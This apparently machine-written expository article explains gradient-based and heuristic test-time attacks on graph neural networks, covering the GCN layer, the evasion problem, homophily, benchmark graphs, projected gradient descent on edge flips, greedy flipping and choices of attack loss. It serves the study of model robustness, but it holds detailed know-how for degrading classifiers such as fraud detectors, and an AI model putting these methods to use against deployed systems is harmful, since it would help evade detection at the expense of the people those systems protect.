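# Gradient-Based and Heuristic Test-Time Attacks on Graph Neural Networks

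## What a test-time attack on a graph neural network is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that comes as a network, such as papers and their citations or people and their friendships. It computes a representation of each node by combining the node's own features with those of its neighbours. Using the neighbours usually makes predictions more accurate, but it also lets an attacker change what the model computes by adding or deleting a few links, or edges, without altering the model itself. An attack on the input of an already trained model is called a test-time attack, or evasion attack. Some methods search for damaging edge changes by following the gradient, the derivative of the model's error with respect to each possible edge. Others use simple rules that need little computation. The heuristic DICE, for example, randomly deletes edges within classes and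 adds edges between them. How much gradient-based methods improve on heuristics depends on the graph, the model and the attacker's knowledge.

### Graphs and the GCN layer

Two matrices describe a graph with N nodes. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of attributes per node. In Cora, a citation network used in most papers on graph attacks, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and each row of X records which words a paper contains. Each paper belongs to one of seven topics, and node classification means predicting the topics of most papers from the known topics of a few. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a model on 20 labelled papers per topic, but training also used the words and citations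 of every paper, including those in the test set. This is called transductive learning.

The same work introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual victim in attack experiments. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat A\, H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat A = D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,D^{-1/2}.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node and starts out as X, $W^{(l)}$ contains the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. The standard model stacks two such layers and turns the final scores into class probabilities.

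The graph enters only through $\hat A$. Adding the identity matrix I to A gives every node a link to itself, so that its own features stay in the sum. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry $d_u$ counts the neighbours of node u plus u itself. Multiplying by $D^{-1/2}$ on the left divides row u by $\sqrt{d_u}$, and multiplying on the right divides column v by $\sqrt{d_v}$. An edge between u and v, which was a 1 in A, therefore carries the weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, and for a single node the layer reads

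$$h_u^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{v \in N(u)\cup\{u\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\; h_v^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big),$$

where N(u) is the set of u's neighbours.

Without the scaling, a paper with 100 citation links would have sums roughly fifty times as large as those of a paper with one. Dividing by $d_u$ alone would fix that and give a plain average over the neighbours. Splitting the division between the degrees of both nodes also gives less weight to neighbours that have many links. Kipf and Welling also had a numerical reason for the exact form. They first derived $I + D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so repeated layers could make signals and gradients explode or vanish. They avoided this by adding the self-links before normalising.

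These weights affect how much an attacker can change by adding an edge. Suppose a node u has two neighbours, so $d_u = 3$. A new edge from u to a node with a single neighbour gets the weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 3} \approx 0.29$. A new edge to a hub with 99 neighbours gets $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 101} \approx 0.05$, about a sixth as much. Either edit also lowers the weight of u's own features from 1/3 to 1/4 and the weight of each of its old edges by about 13%. If u had started with a hundred neighbours, the new edge would be one small term among many.

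### The evasion problem

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Up to notation it is

$$\max_{\tilde A}\; \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le \Delta,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the trained GNN with fixed parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal L$ measures how far its predictions are from the true classes, and $\tilde A$ is the edited graph. The double bars count the entries in which the two matrices differ, and $\Delta$ is the budget. An undirected edge occupies two entries of A, so some authors write the limit as 2Δ; the budget always means a number of edges here, each of them either new or deleted.

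Exhaustive search is infeasible even on a small graph. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so the attacker could flip any of about 3.7 million node pairs. There are about 6.7 trillion ways to choose just two flips, and a common budget of 5% of the edges allows about 250.

The budget stands in for an assumption that is hard to check, that the edits have not changed the right answer. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) require a valid edit to leave the node's true class unchanged. Lacking a perfect way to judge that, they cap the number of changed edges and keep the changes close to the target. Their motivating example is a criminal who improves his credit rating by befriending creditworthy people online. Nettack, the attack that Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduce in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, adds two constraints to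 the cap. Its changes must go undetected by a strict statistical test on the distribution of node degrees, and any word it adds to a node must plausibly co-occur with the words already there. Many later evaluations keep the cap and drop these tests. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that an outsider may lack the access needed to change existing links and that such edits might be detected, so it turns to attacks that add new nodes.

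Methods for attacking images only partly carry over to graphs. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an invisible amount in the direction of the gradient, but an edge either exists or does not, so it cannot be changed by a small amount. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that gradient methods did not suit graphs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids the problem by letting edges take fractional values during the search.

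Nodes also depend on one another, unlike images. In a two-layer GCN, one new edge can alter the scores of every node within two steps of either end, partly because the edge changes the degrees in the weights. An attacker can therefore change a node's predicted class without editing that node's own links or features. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack, and they call editing the target itself a direct attack. Their example of an influencer attack is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change how the model classifies an account he doesn't control.

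### Goals, timing and knowledge

A poisoning attack edits the graph before training, so the model's parameters depend on the edits. The attacker must solve a nested optimisation problem, choosing $\tilde A$ to maximise the loss of a model trained on $\tilde A$. Zügner and colleagues considered this the realistic case for transductive learning, since the test nodes already take part in training and changing the graph would mean retraining the model. That is reasonable for citation networks with a single fixed snapshot, but less so where a company trains a model once and runs it on a graph that keeps changing. Evasion attacks are also easier to compare, because the parameters stay fixed and any difference in the predictions comes from the edits alone.

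Attacks also differ in scope. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one node and has its own budget, often between one and five edges. A global attack tries to lower accuracy across many nodes with one shared budget, typically a percentage of all edges, and must choose which nodes to attack. The two budgets are not directly comparable. Changing five edges around a paper with three citations alters most of its neighbourhood, while changing 5% of Cora's edges, spread over 2,708 papers, comes to about one edge for every eleven papers.

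Papers differ in the terms they use for an attacker's knowledge. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, use "white-box" for an attacker with full access to the model's parameters and the labels, and "black-box" for one with access to neither. Their "grey-box" attacker knows the training data and labels, and computes the attack on a surrogate model that it trains to stand in for the real one. Dai and colleagues subdivide black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees the model's confidence scores or only its predicted classes, and by whether it may query the model about the nodes it wants to attack. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* uses "black-box" for attacks that rely on a surrogate, which Ngo and colleagues would call "grey-box".

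Whose gradient an attack follows matters more than the attack's name. PGD can use the victim model's own gradient or that of a surrogate. Using a surrogate makes it a transfer attack, which works only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. Geisler and colleagues argue that the white-box setting is useful to defenders because, although few real attackers know everything about the model, an attacker who does gives the best available estimate of the worst case. A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust, so the choice between the surrogate and the real model directly affects how informative a robustness test is.

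### Margin and misclassification rate

For a node v with true class y, the margin is the model's score for y minus its highest score for any other class:

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \ne y} g(v)_c.$$

The model misclassifies a node when the node's margin is below zero. An attack on a correctly classified node succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero, and nodes that start with a small margin are usually misclassified first.

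The misclassification rate is the share of evaluated nodes that the model gets wrong, so a higher rate means a stronger attack. The rate before an attack depends on which nodes a study evaluates. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) counts errors over all test nodes, and its GCN misclassifies 18.2% of them on Cora before any attack. Ngo and colleagues target only nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph, so their rate starts at zero. A rate of 28% after an attack would be an increase of about 10 percentage points in the first study and 28 in the second.

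### Homophily and heterophily

Whether a GCN gains from its neighbours depends on who links to whom. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a class, as when papers mostly cite work from their own area. Heterophily is the opposite tendency. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, give fraudsters as an example, who rarely link to other fraudsters. The simplest measure is edge homophily. With m edges in the graph, of which $m_{same}$ join two nodes that share a class, it is

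$$h_{edge} = m_{same}/m.$$

It has a flaw, as Platonov and colleagues point out. If every node linked to exactly one node of each class, the links would say nothing about class, yet the measure would be 0.5 with two classes and 0.025 with forty. They recommend adjusted homophily, which subtracts the value that random wiring would produce and rescales the rest:

$$h_{adj} = \frac{h_{edge} - \sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar p(k)^2},$$

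with $\bar p(k)$ the share of edge ends that belong to class k.

The correction changes how to read the label "heterophilous". *Revealing the Pitfalls and Re-Evaluating the Advancement of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) gives an edge homophily of 0.22 for Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages in five classes. If the five classes held equal shares of the edge ends, random wiring would give 0.20 and the adjusted value would be about 0.03. Squirrel's links therefore look nearly unrelated to whether two pages share a class, rather than strongly biased against it. Neighbours can also be informative when homophily is low. If class 1 links only to class 2 and class 3 only to class 4, every edge crosses classes, yet a node's neighbours reveal its class. Platonov and colleagues propose a separate measure, label informativeness, to capture this. Rules like DICE, which treat a cross-class edge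 as harmful by default, may therefore misjudge which edges do harm.

### The graphs in the experiments

Seven graphs recur in the comparisons. The node and edge counts for Polblogs come from Zügner and colleagues, who kept only its largest connected component. The counts for the other six come from Ngo and colleagues.

| Graph | Nodes and edges stand for | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
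| Cora | papers, citations | 2,708 | 5,069 | 7 | homophilous |
| Citeseer | papers, citations | 3,327 | 3,668 | 6 | homophilous |
| PubMed | papers, citations | 19,717 | 44,325 | 3 | homophilous |
| Polblogs | US political blogs, links | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | homophilous |
| ogbn-arxiv | computer science papers, citations | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | homophilous |
| Chameleon | Wikipedia pages, links | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 | heterophilous |
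| Squirrel | Wikipedia pages, links | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | heterophilous |

Kipf and Welling list 5,429 edges for Cora and 4,732 for Citeseer, but other papers report different counts, probably because many attack papers keep only the largest connected part of a graph. Because the counts differ, "5% of the edges" is a different number of edges from one paper to the next. Cora-ML, which the Nettack experiments use, is a different network from Cora, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

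The five citation and blog graphs also differ in density. Citeseer has barely more edges than nodes, so a single new edge can be a large part of a paper's neighbourhood. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) introduced ogbn-arxiv, where the task is to predict which of forty subject areas a paper belongs to. The type in the table depends on the task as well as the network. Another benchmark uses the same papers and citations but takes publication date as the label, and its edge homophily is only 0.22.

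Chameleon and Squirrel need more caution because, according to *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023), both contain duplicated nodes. One group of 48 nodes in Squirrel shares the same traffic figure and the same 15 neighbours. Copies can appear in both the training and test data, which rewards a model for memorising. *Revealing the Pitfalls* reports that a GCN's accuracy on Chameleon drops from 64.2% to 41.5% when the duplicates are removed, leaving 890 nodes. A network that ignores the links drops from 46.7% to 38.1%, so the benefit of using the links shrinks from over 17 points to about 3. Ngo and colleagues attacked graphs with the original node counts, so some of the signal that edge edits destroy there may come from the duplicates.

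### The first attacks

Nettack appeared in May 2018 as the first study of attacks on graphs with node features. It replaces the GCN with a surrogate that omits the nonlinearity, scores every permitted edit on it, and repeatedly makes the best one until the edit budget runs out. A few edits were enough to change the predictions for most targets, and the attack also worked on models that the attacker had not used. Within weeks, Dai and colleagues followed with an attacker that learns by trial and error from the victim's predicted labels alone. They also tried a gradient method, a genetic algorithm and random edits, and wrote that random editing "sometimes [...] can get good attack rate". The Nettack experiments also included a random baseline, which links the target to nodes of other classes.

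All of these attacks targeted single nodes. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced Metattack, the first global poisoning attack on node classification, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. They treated the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and differentiated through training to see how each edge would affect the trained model. A GCN trained on the resulting graph could do worse than a simple classifier that ignores the links. Later in 2019, Xu and colleagues applied PGD to a graph's edges and ran DICE in the same experiments.

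## Projected gradient descent on the adjacency matrix

In 2019, Xu and colleagues introduced an attack that uses numerical optimisation to choose which edges to change. It gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, which measures how far the attack has moved towards adding or removing the edge between them. It adjusts all the numbers together by following the gradient, keeps their sum within the budget, and converts them into whole edge changes only at the end. The basic version is a white-box evasion attack.

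### Edge flips as variables

A matrix S records the attack. Its entry $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the attacker flips the pair (i, j) and 0 otherwise, where a flip means adding the edge if it is missing and deleting it if it exists. A second matrix, C, holds the direction of each possible flip:

$$A' = A + C \circ S, \qquad C = \bar A - A, \qquad \bar A = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - I - A.$$

Here $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the all-ones matrix, so $\bar A$ has a 1 wherever two different nodes have no edge between them. $C$ is therefore +1 for an unlinked pair, −1 for a linked pair, and 0 on the diagonal. Setting a pair's entry of $S$ to 1 adds an edge if the pair is unlinked (0 + 1 = 1) and deletes the edge if the pair is linked (1 − 1 = 0).

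S is symmetric, so it needs only one variable per pair of nodes. Xu and colleagues collect these n = N(N−1)/2 variables in a vector s. For Cora, n is 3,665,278, and a budget of 5% of the edges allows 253 flips, so the attacker is looking for a vector in which about one entry in 14,500 is 1. All but 5,069 of the entries represent edges that do not exist yet, so almost all possible flips are additions.

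The problem is then

$$\min_{s}\; f(s) = \sum_{i} f_i(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k \le \Delta, \quad s \in \{0,1\}^n,$$

where $f_i$ is an attack loss for node i, a number that falls as the model's prediction for that node gets worse. It plays the role of the loss $\mathcal L$ from the evasion problem with the sign reversed. Xu and colleagues tried two versions, one built on cross-entropy and one on the margin, and the choice turns out to matter a good deal for global attacks. Either version needs a label for each attacked node. For the test nodes they used labels that a separately trained model predicted, rather than the true ones.

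The same formulation covers attacks on a single node if the attacker keeps only the variables for pairs that include the target, which leaves 2,707 variables on Cora. Ngo and colleagues run this targeted form of PGD using gradients from a surrogate model.

### Relaxation and the gradient step

When the entries of s can only be 0 or 1, the attacker cannot make the small changes that a gradient describes. Xu and colleagues therefore let each entry take any value in [0, 1]. An entry of 0.3 adds an edge of weight 0.3 to A′ if the pair is unlinked, and reduces the existing edge's weight to 0.7 if the pair is linked.

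A GCN can process such a graph without modification, because its layers only multiply and add the entries of the adjacency matrix. In the earlier example, a node with two neighbours gained an edge to a node with one. If that edge has weight s, the GCN normalises it to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{(3+s)(2+s)}},$$

because a partial edge adds only a partial amount to each degree. The value rises from 0 without the edge to about 0.17 for half an edge and the familiar 0.29 for a full one. It changes smoothly, so the loss has a derivative with respect to s.

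By the chain rule, the derivative for a pair (i, j) is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{ij}} = C_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A'_{ij}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial A'_{ji}}\right).$$

The two terms appear because an undirected edge fills two entries of the matrix. The factor $C_{ij}$ reverses the sign for existing edges, where raising $s_{ij}$ lowers the edge's weight. A negative derivative thus always means that moving towards the flip helps the attacker, whether the flip is an addition or a deletion. Each iteration takes one step against the gradient,

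$$a = s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f(s^{(t-1)}).$$

Xu and colleagues ran 200 iterations with a step size of $200/\sqrt{t}$, which starts at 200 and falls to about 14 by the last iteration. Geisler and colleagues scale the step size with the budget so that they don't have to retune it for each one.

The loss is not convex in s, so the search is not guaranteed to find the best point, and the starting point can affect the result. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that starting from all zeros sometimes caused convergence problems. Their alternative is to start from the edge flips produced by an attack on a different model.

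### Projection onto the budget

After a gradient step, the vector a usually breaks the rules. Some entries are negative, some may exceed 1, and the sum can be far above the budget. The projection replaces a with the closest vector that satisfies both constraints:

$$\Pi(a) = \arg\min_{s}\; \tfrac12 \sum_k (s_k - a_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le s_k \le 1, \quad \sum_k s_k \le \Delta.$$

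To solve this, Xu and colleagues attach a multiplier μ ≥ 0 to the budget and keep the limits 0 and 1 as they are. The function to minimise becomes

$$\sum_k \Big(\tfrac12 (s_k - a_k)^2 + \mu s_k\Big) - \mu\Delta.$$

For a fixed μ, each variable now appears in a term of its own, so one can minimise the terms separately. The derivative of a single term is $s_k - a_k + \mu$, which is zero at $s_k = a_k - \mu$. The term is a parabola, so if that point lies outside [0, 1], the best permitted value is the nearer end of the interval. Hence

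$$s_k = \text{clip}(a_k - \mu),$$

where clip turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1.

The remaining optimality conditions determine $\mu$. The solution must stay within the budget, $\mu$ cannot be negative, and the product $\mu\,(\sum_k s_k - \Delta)$ must be zero. If clipping $a$ already brings the sum within the budget, then $\mu = 0$ and the clipped vector is the solution. Otherwise $\mu$ is positive and the entries must add up to exactly $\Delta$. Since the squared distance is strictly convex and the constraints define a convex set, only one vector meets all these conditions, and it is the feasible vector closest to $a$.

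For four candidate flips with a = (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.2) and a budget of 1, clipping alone gives (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0). These entries sum to 2, which exceeds the budget, so the shift μ must be positive. If the first three entries stay positive after the shift, they sum to 2 − 3μ. Setting this equal to 1 gives μ = 1/3 and a result of about (0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0), where the first three entries are positive, as assumed.

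With 3.7 million entries, no one can guess which will stay positive. Bisection avoids the guess. The sum of the clipped entries never increases as μ grows, so one can search for the right μ by halving an interval. At μ = max(a) every shifted entry is zero or less, and the sum is 0. At μ = min(a) − 1 every shifted entry is at least 1, and the sum is n. The right value lies between these two. In the example the interval runs from −1.2 to 0.9:

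| Interval for μ | Midpoint | Sum of clipped entries | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.200 to 0.900 | −0.150 | 2.400 | raise μ |
| −0.150 to 0.900 | 0.375 | 0.875 | lower μ |
| −0.150 to 0.375 | 0.113 | 1.663 | raise μ |
| 0.113 to 0.375 | 0.244 | 1.269 | raise μ |
| 0.244 to 0.375 | 0.309 | 1.072 | raise μ |
| 0.309 to 0.375 | 0.342 | 0.973 | lower μ |

After six rounds, the interval has narrowed to 0.309–0.342, which contains the true value of 1/3. Eighteen rounds would determine μ to within 0.00001. Each round takes one pass over the vector, so the projection takes little compute even on a graph the size of Cora. Geisler and colleagues also cap the number of rounds, because rounding errors can cause problems on very large graphs.

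Subtracting the same amount from every entry sets the weak ones to exactly zero, so the result is usually sparse, though Geisler and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed. Dividing every entry by two would also have met the budget in the example, but it would have left every positive entry positive, and on Cora there could be millions of them.

The projection also makes the candidate flips compete for the budget. Suppose the next gradient step leaves the first entry of (0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0) unchanged and adds 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 to the others. The sum is now about 1.7. If all four entries stayed positive, μ would be 0.175, but that would make the last entry negative. Only three entries therefore stay positive, and the correct shift is about 0.2, which gives (0.37, 0.47, 0.17, 0). The first flip has lost its lead because the others gained more, even though the gradient step did not lower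 its entry. Once the search has used up the budget, an entry needs repeated increases from the gradient to keep its value, so the attack can abandon a choice that looked good early on.

The simple formula works only when a single budget covers the whole graph. Limits on the changes at each node require a different projection. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a later attack, LRBCD, goes through the edges in descending order of gradient score and accepts only those that keep every node within its limit.

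### From probabilities to edges

At the end of the search, the vector still contains fractions, but each flip must either be made or not. Xu and colleagues treat each entry as the probability of making that flip. They draw 20 random vectors of zeros and ones, sampling each entry independently with its own probability of being 1. They discard the vectors that exceed the budget and keep the best of the rest. Their algorithm defines "best" as the lowest attack loss, while their experiments used the highest misclassification rate.

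Suppose the search had stopped at (0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0) with a budget of one flip. A single draw contains no flips 26% of the time, exactly one flip 50% of the time, and two or three flips the remaining 24% of the time. Draws with two or three flips exceed the budget, and the attack discards them rather than trimming them. The single flip is the first candidate in 33% of all draws, the second in 15% and the third in 2%.

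A single draw would therefore be unreliable. Over 20 draws, the chance of drawing a candidate on its own at least once is above 99.9% for the first candidate, 96% for the second, and only 31% for the third. The attack therefore almost always tests both leading candidates as real edges on the actual model, and it can pick the second if that one does more damage. This step takes little compute, since each draw needs one run of the model and no gradient, while the search needs 200 gradient computations.

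The projection keeps the sum of the probabilities, which is the expected number of flips, within the budget, but an individual draw can still exceed it. If the budget is a whole number, each draw stays within it at least half the time, so the chance that 20 draws in a row exceed it is below one in a million.

A more common problem is that a draw leaves part of the budget unused. If the search on Cora ended with 506 pairs at 0.5 each, the number of flips in a draw would average 253 with a standard deviation of about 11, and a typical valid draw would leave about nine flips unused. If it ended with 253 pairs at 1, every draw would be identical and use the whole budget. The sampling therefore loses less when the final values are closer to 0 or 1.

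Later versions of the attack change this last step. Geisler and colleagues replace the first draw with the Δ largest entries, which ensures that at least one candidate is valid and usually uses the full budget. They say this makes the attack stronger but may introduce bias. Mujkanovic and colleagues draw 100 samples that all respect the budget. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the relaxed search to a related problem and keeps only the largest entries, without sampling. Two studies that report results for "PGD" may therefore have used attacks of different strength, even with the same loss and number of steps.

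All these versions convert to whole edges only once. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) explains the problem with rounding at every step. If an entry starts at 0 and a gradient step raises it to 0.2, rounding returns it to 0, and the same happens at every later step, so the search never moves. The paper presents rounding at every step as standard PGD, but the attack of Xu and colleagues projects onto the fractional set and converts to whole numbers only at the end.

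*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) applies the same approach to multigraphs, in which two nodes can share several edges, as two bank accounts can share many transactions. The attack relaxes the incidence matrix, which records the nodes each edge touches, instead of the adjacency matrix. The number of variables then grows with the number of edges times the number of nodes, so the paper uses a version of PR-BCD to save memory.

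### One-shot and greedy flipping

Gradients can also guide an attack without a relaxed search. The method that needs the least computation takes the gradient once, on the clean graph, and flips the Δ pairs with the strongest gradients in the harmful direction. These flips would minimize the loss under the budget if the loss were linear in s, with the slope it has on the clean graph.

The real loss isn't linear, and the gradient on the clean graph doesn't capture how flips affect one another, so a one-shot attack can use five flips on a node that needed only one. Like all gradient attacks, it also has some error because, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out, a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to single edges, not of whole flips made together.

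Greedy flipping computes the gradient again after every change. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, built an attack on a single node in this way and called it FGA. It has four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the target node's cross-entropy loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
2. Average the entries for (i, j) and (j, i), since the graph is undirected.
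3. Among the pairs whose sign permits a change, choose the one with the largest absolute value. A positive value calls for adding a missing edge, and a negative one for deleting an existing edge.
4. Make the change and start again on the altered graph, until the budget runs out.

The third step checks the gradient's sign because the attacker cannot use every large gradient. If two nodes already share an edge and the gradient is positive, strengthening the edge would increase the loss, but edges in an unweighted graph cannot be strengthened.

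The name FGA now refers to two algorithms. Mujkanovic and colleagues use it for the one-shot attack, which computes one gradient on the clean graph and makes all flips at once. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses it for the repeated version, as Chen and colleagues did. The two are identical when the budget is one edge but can differ greatly when it is hundreds. Chen and colleagues also retrained the GCN on the altered graph before measuring the damage, so their white-box test is a poisoning experiment. The algorithm works just as well on a fixed model.

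Metattack, the poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, multiplies the gradient for each node pair by $1 - 2a_{uv}$, which is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, and flips the pair with the highest score. This factor does the same job as the matrix C. Zügner and Günnemann rejected ordinary gradient steps on the graph because these would produce a dense matrix full of fractions. The projection and final sampling in PGD address that objection.

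To compare PGD fairly with Metattack, Xu and colleagues removed the retraining from Metattack, so that both attacks targeted the same fixed GCN and the comparison was between search methods. PGD raised the misclassification rate more than Metattack's greedy flipping on both of their graphs.

For the 253 flips on Cora, the three ways of using the gradient compare as follows:

| Attack | Gradient computations | What changes per gradient | Can it abandon an early choice? |
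|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | all 253 flips | no |
| Greedy flipping | 253 | one flip | rarely |
| PGD, settings of Xu and colleagues | 200, plus 20 runs of the model | fractions on every pair | yes |

Greedy flipping needs more gradients as the budget grows, while the user chooses the number of PGD steps. At this budget the two need about the same amount of computation, and the main difference is how readily they revise early flips. The first greedy flip is the best single flip according to the gradient, but it may not belong in the best set of 253. Geisler and colleagues also built a greedy attack that spreads its flips evenly over a fixed number of rounds, and observed that it rarely reverses a flip. They consider this a particular handicap against models other than the GCN.

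Mujkanovic and colleagues mention one practical advantage of greedy attacks. A greedy attack can be stopped after any number of flips, so a run with 253 flips contains the attack for every smaller budget. PGD projects onto one budget and needs a new run for each. Plotting accuracy at ten budgets therefore takes one greedy run or ten PGD runs. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest the one-shot version of FGA for quick trials while designing an attack, because it needs only one gradient, and PGD for the final test.

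They also use a greedy attack without gradients for single nodes. At each step it tries every possible flip that touches the target or one of its neighbours, runs the model on each resulting graph, and keeps the most damaging flip. The number of model runs grows with the budget, the number of nodes and the target's degree, which is practical for one node but not for a global attack. The score for each single flip is exact, so the attack avoids relaxation error, but it still chooses flips one at a time.

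### The min-max variant

Xu and colleagues also attack a model that can respond by retraining. The attacker minimises the loss f over s while the model's weights W maximise it, which gives

$$\min_{s}\;\max_{W}\; f(s, W).$$

The algorithm alternates between the weights W and the edge variables s. It takes one or more gradient steps on W, which improve the model on the currently altered graph, then one projected step on s, as in ordinary PGD. Xu and colleagues took 20 steps on W for each step on s in their test on retrained models. The alternation is a way to approach poisoning without differentiating through a whole training run. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that it is weaker than computing an ordinary evasion attack and training a model on the altered graph. Their own poisoning attack, Meta-PGD, keeps the relaxation and the projection but takes its gradient through the entire training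 procedure, as Metattack does.

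## Attack losses and attacks on large graphs

PGD follows the gradient of a loss that the attacker chooses. The choice matters little for a single target, because the whole budget goes to one node, and Geisler and colleagues consider ordinary cross-entropy usually good enough. A global attack also has to choose which nodes to target. With 253 flips for Cora's 2,708 nodes, it must leave most of them alone, and making a wrong prediction worse or a confident one slightly less confident doesn't help. PGD selects targets through its loss, which is a sum over nodes. The nodes with the steepest terms produce the largest gradients and attract most of the flips.

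### How each loss picks its victims

Let $z_c$ be the model's raw score, or logit, for class c, and $p_c$ the probability that the model computes from it. For a node with true class y, the margin in logits is $M = z_y - \max_{c \ne y} z_c$. Four losses that an attacker can maximise are, for one node,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross-entropy:} \quad & -\log p_y \\
\text{Carlini-Wagner:} \quad & \min(-M,\, 0) \\
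\text{masked cross-entropy:} \quad & -\log p_y \ \text{ if } M > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 \\
\text{tanh margin:} \quad & -\tanh(M)
\end{aligned}$$

Xu and colleagues used cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss, named after an earlier attack on image classifiers. The Carlini-Wagner loss rises as the margin M shrinks and stops at zero once the prediction is wrong. Some papers also apply this name to the uncapped −M, which Geisler and colleagues call the margin loss. Geisler and colleagues introduced the tanh margin and masked cross-entropy, which averages only over correctly classified nodes.

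Consider three nodes in a two-class problem, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.52 and 0.98 for the true class. The model misclassifies the first, barely gets the second right, and is almost certain of the third. Their logit margins $M$ are about −2.94, 0.08 and 3.89. The attack lowers the true-class logit, so the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that logit measures how much weight the loss gives a node. This size is $1 - p_y$ for cross-entropy and $1 - \tanh^2(M)$ for the tanh margin.

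| Loss | Already wrong (0.05) | Near the boundary (0.52) | Confident (0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Margin without the cap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy (before averaging) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Tanh margin | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

Cross-entropy gives the misclassified node twice the weight of the node near the decision boundary, although further edge flips against the misclassified node cannot lower accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner loss gives the misclassified node no weight and the other two equal weight, so the attack may use flips on the confidently classified node without ever changing its class. The tanh margin gives the node near the boundary about 90 times the weight of the misclassified node and about 600 times the weight of the confidently classified one.

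Geisler and colleagues state two conditions for a good global loss. Its gradient should be zero on nodes that the model already misclassifies, and among correctly classified nodes it should be steeper the closer a node is to the boundary. With ψ for the margin in probabilities, which runs from −1 to 1, this reads

$$\text{(I)}\;\; \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_y}\Big|_{\psi<0} = 0, \qquad \text{(II)}\;\; \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_y}\Big|_{\psi_0} < \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_y}\Big|_{\psi_1} \;\text{ for } 0 < \psi_0 < \psi_1 .$$

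The derivatives on correctly classified nodes are negative, so the smaller derivative in (II) means a steeper slope. Cross-entropy violates (I), and the Carlini-Wagner loss violates (II). Masked cross-entropy satisfies both when there are two classes.

They also proved that a loss with both properties leads to the lowest possible accuracy if the attacker takes the nodes one at a time, in the order of their gradients. The proof assumes that flips aimed at one node do not affect the others, and that a node with a larger margin never needs fewer flips. If the best plan included a node with a large margin and left out one with a smaller margin, swapping them would need no extra flips and would misclassify just as many nodes. Attacking the smallest margins first is therefore at least as good. Both assumptions are simplifications, and they are most plausible when the budget is small and the graph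 is large, since the attacked neighbourhoods then rarely overlap. On Cora-ML, one flip was enough to misclassify each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins.

### What a better loss gains

To see which nodes the edge flips affect, Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on directed graphs, where each changed edge affects exactly one node. On PubMed, with a budget of 1% of the edges, the attack using cross-entropy used much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified. In similar runs, accuracy fell in the first steps and then recovered almost to its clean level, while the loss kept rising. The effect was weaker with two or three layers and undirected edges, because each flip then affects several nodes.

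*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) describes the same problem as a vicious circle. Nodes with low confidence produce the largest cross-entropy gradients, so the attack lowers their confidence further. As the number of these nodes grows, less of the budget reaches other nodes. The paper gives every node equal weight, which breaks the circle but does not favour nodes near the decision boundary.

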